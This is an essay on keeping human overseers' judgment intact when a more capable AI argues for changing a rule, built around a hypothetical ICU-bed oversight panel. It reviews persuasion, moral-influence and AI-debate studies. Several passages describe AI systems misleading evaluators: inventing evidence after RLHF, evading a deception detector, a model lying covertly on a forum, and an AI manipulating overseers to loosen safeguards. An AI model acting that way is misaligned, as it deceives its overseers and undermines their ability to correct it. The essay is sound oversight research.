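# How Human Overseers Can Keep Their Own Judgment When a More Capable AI Argues With Them

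## What are overseers being protected from, and what would count as success?

Human oversight of AI means that people keep the authority to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. An overseer is a person with that authority. The European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that one reason for human oversight is that the law can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm.

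Human oversight works best when the overseer can judge the matter at least as well as the system. This becomes less likely as AI systems get better at reasoning and arguing. The system an overseer is supposed to control may then make a moral argument that the overseer cannot answer. A moral update is a change in an overseer's view of what is right after hearing an argument. Some moral updates are improvements, since people do give up bad rules because someone persuaded them to. Others are mistakes, and the difficulty is reducing these without losing the improvements.

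### A panel and a rule about hospital beds

Suppose that a group of hospitals uses an AI system to assign intensive-care beds, and a panel of five people oversees it. One rule forbids the system from giving a patient's bed to someone who would benefit more unless the first patient's doctor agrees. The system sends the panel a memo arguing that this rule is morally wrong because it lets survival depend on who arrived first. It argues that people with good chances die waiting while patients who will almost certainly die anyway keep their beds, and that no member of the panel would defend time of arrival as a reason for one person to live and another to die. The members raise objections, and the system gives a good answer to each, then asks them to change the rule.

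This imaginary case follows one that the computer engineer Wei Dai described in a comment under Stuart_Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), an essay on whether an AI can be helpful to its user while keeping the user in control. Dai's AI tells its user that he should perhaps hold a value he doesn't hold, and offers to schedule time to lay out the arguments on both sides. The AI is fully honest, but its skewed grasp of moral philosophy leads it to overrate some types of argument and underrate others. Its effort to make the arguments easy to follow also makes them very convincing. The user can get an honest answer to every question and still end up believing something wrong.

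### Why the panel can neither check the argument nor defer to it

The panel can use hospital records to check some of the memo's claims, such as how many people died waiting for a bed. But records can't settle whether a patient who already has a bed has a stronger claim to it than a newcomer, and ethics has no equivalent of the software that verifies a mathematical proof line by line. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay on LessWrong, takes seriously the possibility that philosophy, especially ethics, is harder to evaluate than other conceptual work that AIs might do. When the system reasons better than the panel's members, their failure to find a flaw in its argument is weak evidence that there is none.

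A persuasive argument may be unsound, so overseers shouldn't simply take an AI system's word, even though a better reasoner is presumably right more often. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI systems, can widen the gap between persuasiveness and soundness. People rate a model's answers, and the developers train the model to produce answers that earn high ratings. The training rewards correct answers only to the extent that the raters can tell they are correct.

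Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects evaluators' judgment of a model's answers. They gave 35 evaluators questions about passages several thousand words long, along with the model's answer and its argument for it, and three minutes to judge each answer. After the training, evaluators approved the model's answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the version of the training, but the answers were barely more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other. Without being instructed to deceive, the model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments containing subtle causal fallacies.

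These were small models by today's standards, and the evaluators were in a hurry, whereas a panel could take weeks. But Wen and colleagues could at least detect the problem, because their questions had known answers. If a developer hired professional philosophers to grade a model's moral arguments, the training would reward whatever philosophers find convincing, and nobody would have an answer key to check whether the arguments were correct.

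Even when a persuasive AI's argument is good, it can leave overseers less able to rely on their own conclusions. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that systems that are extremely persuasive but not reliably truthful produce "undercutting defeat", which is a reason to distrust how one reached a belief, whether or not the belief is true. Someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it has no evidence that the wall is white, but can no longer rely on its looking red. A panel member who finds the memo convincing, but knows that the system could have argued the opposite just as convincingly, has a similar reason not to rely on being convinced.

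### Persuasion, manipulation and cases that fit neither

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and that leaves the person free to reflect. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction and emphasises whether the person is fully aware of the influence. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most dangerous manipulation works on people who do not fully realise how or why their judgment is changing. The bed memo is persuasion if it sets out the survival figures fairly and its argument holds up under questioning. It would be manipulation if the system left out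 how often doctors' predictions of death turn out wrong because it expected that fact to lose it the vote, even if every sentence in the memo were true.

Dai's honest but mistaken AI is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) covers accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, along with philosophers who doubt that the word has a definition. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator passes off arguments as sound while knowing they are faulty, so on her account Dai's AI manipulates nobody. Michael Klenk requires only that the influencer disregard whether the method reveals real reasons to the other person, and a system shaped by years of approval ratings might well meet that description. A panel that knew everything about how the memo came about could therefore still disagree over whether to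 call it manipulation.

A real panel would know far less. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, suggested in reply to Armstrong that a user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation and then probe the answer for inconsistencies. An AI with something to hide would have to keep many lies consistent with each other. This questioning would catch some cases. Armstrong answered that truthful replies can mislead too, and Dai's example involves no lie.

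Technical detection can also fail. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for deception in a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on models that had become misleading as a by-product of ordinary training. Counting manipulative cues is also unreliable. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

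It makes little difference to the patients whether the panel adopts a bad rule through trickery or honest error. A safeguard that starts working only once someone has identified manipulation would miss the honest error. Christiano accepted part of this argument. He acknowledged that people who must settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI's help, and he wanted an AI to be conservative about irreversible commitments.

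### Two acceptance rates

Testing whether a safeguard worked requires measuring both the share of sound arguments that overseers accept (the correct acceptance rate) and the share of unsound arguments that they accept (the wrongful acceptance rate). Counting only the bad arguments they reject would give a perfect score to a panel that rejects everything. The gap between the two rates shows discrimination, which is how well overseers tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Research on AI advice makes a similar distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

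Suppose that the panel hears 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments, and that without any safeguard it accepts 60 of each.

| | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Gap (percentage points) | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Safeguard A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Safeguard B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 140 |

Safeguard A halves the number of unsound arguments the panel accepts, but only by making the panel stubborn. The panel still accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often, and it now rejects 70 sound ones, which can do harm when the AI is right. Safeguard B improves the panel's judgment. Under B, the panel is twice as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one, so its acceptance is now some evidence that an argument is sound. But B lets through more unsound arguments than A does, and 40 in 100 is far too many for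 irreversible decisions.

The total number of right decisions is a less reliable guide than it looks, because it depends on how often the AI is right. If only 10 of every 100 arguments were sound, the stubborn panel would decide 66 correctly and the discriminating panel 62. If 90 were sound, the stubborn panel would decide 34 correctly and the discriminating panel 78. Nobody can say in advance which of these cases applies to the bed memo.

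Real data show the same effect. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks with known answers, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI adviser, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and 20% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. The researchers compared this with having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, break the tie. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was correct and 53% of those where it was wrong. The gap was only slightly larger, at 18 points, but overall accuracy was about 4.5 points higher. Most of that gain came from siding more often with an AI that was right 77% of the time, and the same habit would have lowered accuracy with a less reliable AI.

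The gap has a weakness as a measure, since it can shrink when people merely become more cautious. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first developed for tasks such as reading radar screens, corrects for this. It assumes that every argument makes an impression of some strength, that sound arguments make a stronger impression on average, and that overseers accept whatever passes a threshold. The distance between the average impressions, written d′, is

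d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(wrongful acceptance rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Safeguard B gives a d′ of about 1.1. A panel with the same d′ and a stricter threshold might accept 43% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones. Its gap is 33 points instead of 40, though its members are exactly as perceptive.

Psychologists have had this argument about misinformation. Several teams built games that teach the tricks behind false news, and players came to believe fewer false headlines. Some reanalyses then found that players had only become readier to call any headline false, including true ones. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that participants did get better at telling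 true from false. Other analysts, also pooling dozens of experiments, still find mainly a greater readiness to call things false. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a further factor, myside bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing views. This bias would matter to a panel whose members wrote the bed rule themselves.

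All these studies used headlines or questions whose answers the researchers knew. For moral arguments, even deciding which ones are sound is difficult.

### Where each safeguard acts

Some of the safeguards come from AI research, and others from courts, committees and consumer law. They apply at different points between when the memo arrives and when a patient loses a bed.

Several safeguards affect what the panel hears. In a debate, a second AI argues for keeping the rule, and the panel judges between the two AIs. A devil's advocate is someone the chair assigns to argue against the change, regardless of their own view, while authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. A warden is a second AI that reads the conversation and privately warns the members when it detects manipulation.

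Other measures influence the belief as it forms. The chair can give members time to reflect before they take a position. In a Delphi procedure, a coordinator polls the members anonymously over several rounds and sends them a summary of the answers after each one. In the nominal group technique, members write down their views alone, then share them, discuss them and vote privately. Both are ways to keep one persuaded member from swaying the other four.

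When the hospitals decide whether to make the change, they can require several overseers to agree, or have outsiders who never spoke to the system review it. Outside review follows the example of the institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts.

Cooling-off rules apply later still, to the action itself. Under a mandatory wait, the old bed rule stays in force for, say, two weeks. Under a right to cancel, the change goes through unless the panel withdraws it in time. Neither rule by itself makes the members better judges; that depends on what they think about, or whom they talk to, in the meantime.

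The record comes last. It is a log of what the system argued, who accepted it and why, with a named person who must answer for the decision. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to others, can also affect how people think before they decide. A member who knows that a hospital board will ask for reasons may read the memo differently on the first morning.

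## How strongly can AI systems change people's views, including moral ones?

How much a panel needs such safeguards depends on how far an AI can change the views of the people it talks to. The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers, most of them at Oxford University or the UK government's AI Security Institute, preregistered all four experiments, filing their designs and planned analyses before collecting any data.

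In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The figures below are how much more participants' ratings moved than the comparison group's.

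| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, picked the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models still moved people by about 13 points, far more than the debaters did. Some participants switched sides completely. Among those who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

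The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The difference is large, but so little money was at stake that the result may not carry over to large gifts, let alone to a rule about intensive-care beds.

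Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered, the researchers asked participants to rate their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. But a hospital panel might vote within days of reading the memo, and would keep talking to the system afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

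### Limiting how much the AI writes, and how fast

Practice with a coaching tool helped the human debaters little. The researchers invited 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with the tool, which showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. They moved people by 9.7 points, the best human result in the project, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

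The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the gap between it and the coached debaters closed. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The most likely reason is that the unrestricted AI made more checkable factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across all the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt that a partner had made things up had almost no connection with how much of what the partner said was false.

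The hospitals could therefore limit the system to short messages at a human pace. This limit is cheap, easy to enforce, and one of the few measures with direct experimental support. It would also help the panel, whose five members can check 12 claims against hospital records more thoroughly than they can check 37.

However, a cap would take away perhaps only four of the AI's 14 points, because the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The experiment changed speed and length together, so nobody knows which matters more. A panel that reads a memo at its own pace already controls the speed. A limit on length would have to cover the total, because a system could otherwise get round it by sending many short messages. A more capable system might also need fewer words, because it could pick the 12 claims most likely to convince a particular panel.

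Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, so capping the number of claims probably makes people less likely to accept sound and unsound arguments alike, as with the stubborn panel. The cap improves judgment only if the members use the extra time to check what they have read.

### Two experiments on moral judgment

Many policy disputes depend on facts, which gives an AI that knows more facts an advantage. Moral views might be harder to shift, and two experiments published in April 2026 tested this.

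In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, opposing moral outlooks. One reasoned from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to good results, and the other from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. The 124 participants who completed the experiment, all recruited online, first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, chosen at random, and gave a verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

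In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm achieves too little to justify it, and both theories condemn the act. The researchers used a method called process dissociation to turn each person's answers into a utilitarian score, U, and a deontological score, D:

U = share of harmful acts rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

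D = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both theories condemn, but only five of the ten on which they conflict, has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. U measures how much the person's verdicts depend on consequences, and D measures how often the person rejects harm when consequences don't decide the verdict. Both are needed because a single count of "utilitarian" answers can't distinguish someone who cares more about outcomes from someone who minds harm less.

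Each model moved the score that matched its own outlook. The figures below are in standard deviations.

| | Before | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, group with the deontological model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian score, group with the utilitarian model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one, both large effects by psychology's standards. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. About 72% of the deontological group's shift and 81% of the utilitarian group's remained, so waiting two weeks would not by itself have returned these people to their earlier views. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian shifts last better, because an exploratory test found significant fading only in the deontological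 group. This evidence is weak because the groups had only about 60 people each and the utilitarian score also fell, by 0.16 compared with 0.23 for the deontological score.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Of the 160 people who started, 34 dropped out. Nobody went through the three rounds without an AI, so the two groups could only be compared with each other. Because participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, some of them may have remembered their verdicts rather than changed their principles.

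A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. The deontological model's group scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than the control group on the deontological measure, and the utilitarian model's group scored 0.67 higher on the utilitarian one. Participants then gave their opinions on 11 new policies, including compulsory vaccination and the death penalty, that the models had not been set to discuss. In the researchers' analysis, the stronger deontological leaning lowered people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies, while the utilitarian leaning had no detectable effect on any of them.

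This result depends on a statistical model of how one attitude leads to another, so it is less certain than the shifts themselves. If it holds, months of conversation about other cases could change how the bed panel's members weigh rules against outcomes. The system could then have moved their votes on the bed rule before it ever mentioned beds, and no safeguard on the memo would catch that.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used wrongs closer to everyday life, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Fifty-three young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight such cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. For four of the cases, the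 researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to push against the participant's rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, the chatbot made small talk, for example about cats and dogs.

When the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Only 26 people were in that comparison, because many participants had no rating low enough to push up. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 at the follow-up, which 47 people completed. Ratings of the small-talk cases barely moved. The standardised effects right after the conversation were large, at 1.58 for strictness and 0.83 for leniency, although the half-point shift towards leniency is modest on a nine-point scale. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought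 the wrongdoers deserved.

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further movement was not statistically significant in either direction. Several other results only just pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, including the overall comparison at two weeks (p = 0.043).

A deeper problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. The researchers checked high and low ratings in the small-talk cases and found no significant drift over five minutes, but over two weeks the high ratings fell without any persuasion. The evidence for an immediate effect is therefore fairly secure, but the evidence for a lasting one is weaker. Because the small talk never touched the case, the study also can't rule out that discussing a case with anyone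 for five minutes would soften a strong opinion about it.

Neither experiment had an answer key, so we can't calculate a correct or a wrongful acceptance rate from either. But Lyu and colleagues' result is still worrying. People were randomly assigned to a model, and the two groups moved about equally far towards different theories, which contradict each other on half the dilemmas. The theories can't both be right where they conflict, so people took up a mistaken one about as readily as its rival. The reasons offered may not have mattered much. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), researchers gave people advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and the advice swayed them whether or not it came with an argument.

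### Do people resist more when they know it is an AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did not know whether they faced an AI, but overseers do. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that suggest this knowledge makes people less guarded. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the other side. Some thought the partner was a person and others thought it was a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and were more persuaded as a result.

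Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people described its positions as hard-coded or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing with it therefore seemed pointless, and without arguing, people don't come up with the objections that would have protected their own view. Experience may strengthen the belief. In a study reported by MIT Sloan, consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case, and the model defended its answer more forcefully the more they challenged it.

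Other research finds that people discount advice and arguments they believe come from AI, particularly on moral questions. In experiments that Google DeepMind lists as *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral choices, written by people and by language models, and guessed which were which. They agreed less with the justifications they believed were AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies with more than 2,600 people, in which participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI advisers that gave the same advice.

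Differences between the studies help explain why these findings seem to conflict. The sceptical participants were assessing a finished judgment or an adviser, whereas Tomaino's were in a conversation, where the habit of answering back matters. Choosing a time to exercise also isn't a moral question, and people may be more guarded about serious subjects. Yet participants in both April experiments shifted their views when they discussed moral cases with what they knew was a chatbot. General distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people much from being persuaded once a particular AI gives them reasons.

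Distrust may not last, either. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a study in which people viewed an AI's ethical advice more favourably once they had seen how good it could be. A panel that has worked with a competent system for a year will have seen plenty of good advice, so its distrust may fade in the same way. If the distrust did last, it would make the panel stubborn without improving its judgment.

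If overseers don't raise their objections because arguing seems futile, a more useful remedy may be for the hospitals to require every panel member to write some objections down before the vote. The hospitals could then send these to a person rather than to the system.

### Does any of this happen outside the laboratory?

In the autumn of 2026, three writers looked for the influence on public life that such persuasive AI systems should have, and found little of it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results, including one with more than 42,000 British participants in which a conversation moved people's views by around 10 points out of 100. But Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and experimenters pay participants for theirs.

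Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a stronger case from that year's US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending but did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli adds that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience. Tadepalli argues that participants in experiments are unusually easy to persuade because they have agreed to listen, treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and probably do not hold their views very firmly.

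Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Most of the money went to advertisements, whereas the experiments found large effects from conversations. An election result also has too many causes to test one campaign method. The 1.7% reply rate is stronger evidence, but it only shows that most voters would not start a conversation, not what would have happened if they had.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, takes a position between the two. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships, and places current systems between an average person and an average professional. Linch also thinks Hackenburg and colleagues overstate the donation result, since the sums were fractions of a pound.

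But Linch points out that experiments can also underestimate how persuasive AI systems are. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments, written in the style of a Reddit forum for changing minds, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model covertly on the forum, where it reached about the 98th percentile, partly by lying, for instance by posing as a rape victim. Laboratory rules forbid such methods, but an AI trying to mislead its overseers might well use them.

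An overseer resembles the laboratory participant on the point that matters most in this dispute. The panel can't ignore the memo the way voters can ignore a text message, because reading the system's arguments is its job. Hackenburg and colleagues say that sustained text conversations of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Oversight reproduces them every working day, with overseers who are paid, attentive, and expect the system to know things they don't.

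In other ways the panel has better defences than a survey participant. Its members know intensive care, have argued about the bed rule before, and will have to live with the result. Knowledge may help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions after repeated AI arguments. Those who did change their minds tended to trust AI more, to be more agreeable and to enjoy hard thinking more. A hospital would presumably look for people who enjoy hard thinking when it appoints a panel, so it may select members who are easier for an AI to persuade.

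Expertise may not make people aware of being influenced. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86% of participants followed advice from Anthropic's model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. Some of the 86% might have made the same choice without the advice. Still, people who don't notice an influence can't correct for it or log it.

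So the absence of AI persuasion from elections is little reassurance for overseers. The experiments are a better guide than elections to what an overseer faces, although nobody has yet run one on working overseers making real decisions.

### How much time persuasion leaves

Every safeguard depends on persuasion being gradual, because each needs time between when an argument starts to persuade people and when someone acts on it. A second AI has to reply, a critic has to prepare, and outside reviewers have to read the file. The overseers also have to remain unconvinced enough to want these checks.

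So far, an average shift of 13 points out of 100 has left most people near where they started, and about half of those who opposed a proposal still did not support it afterward. A panel whose views shifted that much would still include doubters, who could ask for a second opinion.

Persuasion could also be too gradual to trigger safeguards. If members' views drift a little with each of several hundred routine conversations, it may never occur to anyone to call for a safeguard, and a warden that reads one conversation at a time may find nothing to flag.

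A much more persuasive system that could win over all five members in one sitting could presumably also convince them that the matter was urgent and that the outside review would lead to needless deaths. The hospitals would therefore need to settle the procedure beforehand and give the power to waive it to people who do not talk to the system.

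## Does hearing an opposing AI help a human judge?

In the persuasion experiments, each participant heard one AI argue one side. The hospitals could give their panel a second AI that argues for keeping the bed rule. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this arrangement as a way for people to train and supervise systems that know more than they do.

### How a debate works

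In the original version of AI debate, two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Later experimenters have usually assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. In many of these experiments, both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can tailor its opening to the other's. In the next round, each reads the other's statement and rebuts it. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge gives a verdict.

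Suppose the first AI repeats the memo's argument against letting time of arrival decide who lives. The second AI could answer that the rule is meant instead to protect patients whose doctors have wrongly given up on them. The first might reply that such mistakes are rare, and the second could then point to the hospitals' own records. The panel couldn't settle the original question, but it could check the records to see how often doctors make this mistake.

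The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and an opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never hears everything about the two places, but if both debaters are skilled, each has chosen its best move, so the judge can also infer something about the arguments that neither made.

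To make the idea precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, H, that answers yes or no. A debater defending the claim q can always win if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes.

In words, the first debater has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₂), the first debater has a further answer (x₃), and so on until the program accepts q. With only one statement, the program can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. With many rounds, it can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes working out who wins a long board game if both players play perfectly. The proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, so it describes the best that debate could do. Experiments are needed to find out how well debate works with human judges.

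Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. They assign the answer so that the consultant is right about half the time. Consultancy resembles the panel's original situation, in which the panel heard only from the system that wrote the memo.

### What happened when people judged debates

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Each judge answered before and after three rounds of either a debate, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, or a consultancy, in which one copy argued for one side. The copies had scientific sources to cite. Judges' accuracy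 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

The consultants changed many judges' minds, but in both directions, so the overall fall was small. Rahman and colleagues published counts from which we can calculate how often judges agreed with right and wrong arguments.

| What the AI argued for | Judges agreeing before | Judges agreeing after |
|---|---|---|
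| Correct answer, in consultancy | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect answer, in consultancy | 39% | 63% |
| Correct answer, in debate | 63% | 70% |
| Incorrect answer, in debate | 37% | 30% |

An AI consultant raised judges' agreement with its answer by 22.0 points when it was right and by 23.5 points when it was wrong, so it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often judges accepted correct answers and how often they accepted wrong ones went from 23 points to 21. Debate widened the gap from 26 points to 40. One possible reason for the difference is that people defer to a system that seems to know more than they do, but can't defer to both systems when two disagree. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, warns about the risk of such deference.

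Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the debate judges.

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate, a gain that could be due to chance. The 896 sessions came from just 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than 896 sessions with a different judge each time.

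Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on less familiar facts in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technical subjects. One statement in each pair was true, and the other was false but fit a common-sense misconception. For example, someone who thinks no supersonic aircraft ever worked reliably will find it plausible that the United States studied supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up. In fact, it banned such flights. About half of the participants held the misconception about their subject.

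In the main comparison, 92 people each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each side made three statements of up to 100 words. The number of people who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), with nineteen switching from wrong to right and four switching the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

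The debate group started out less accurate than chance, which makes its improvement look more impressive than it is. Much of the improvement came from people who held the misconception, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while everyone else's rose from 62% to 70%. The debates largely corrected a mistake that the researchers had chosen because it was tempting, so overseers who don't start with such a mistake might gain less. The group's final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so on its own it can't be distinguished from guessing. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher, which left it less room to improve.

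Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before going on to a discussion. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. About 10 points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than 16, and with a sample this large, the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

Hearing an opponent seems to improve people's judgment, by perhaps 7 to 10 points in these two experiments. But they were still wrong in 30% to 41% of cases, far too often for an irreversible decision about intensive-care beds. Neither experiment had a group that read the same evidence in a neutral summary, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information rather than the debaters' disagreement.

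The hospitals couldn't save the panel's time by having a cheaper AI judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges that were given no misconception to start with. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

### What the judge doesn't already know

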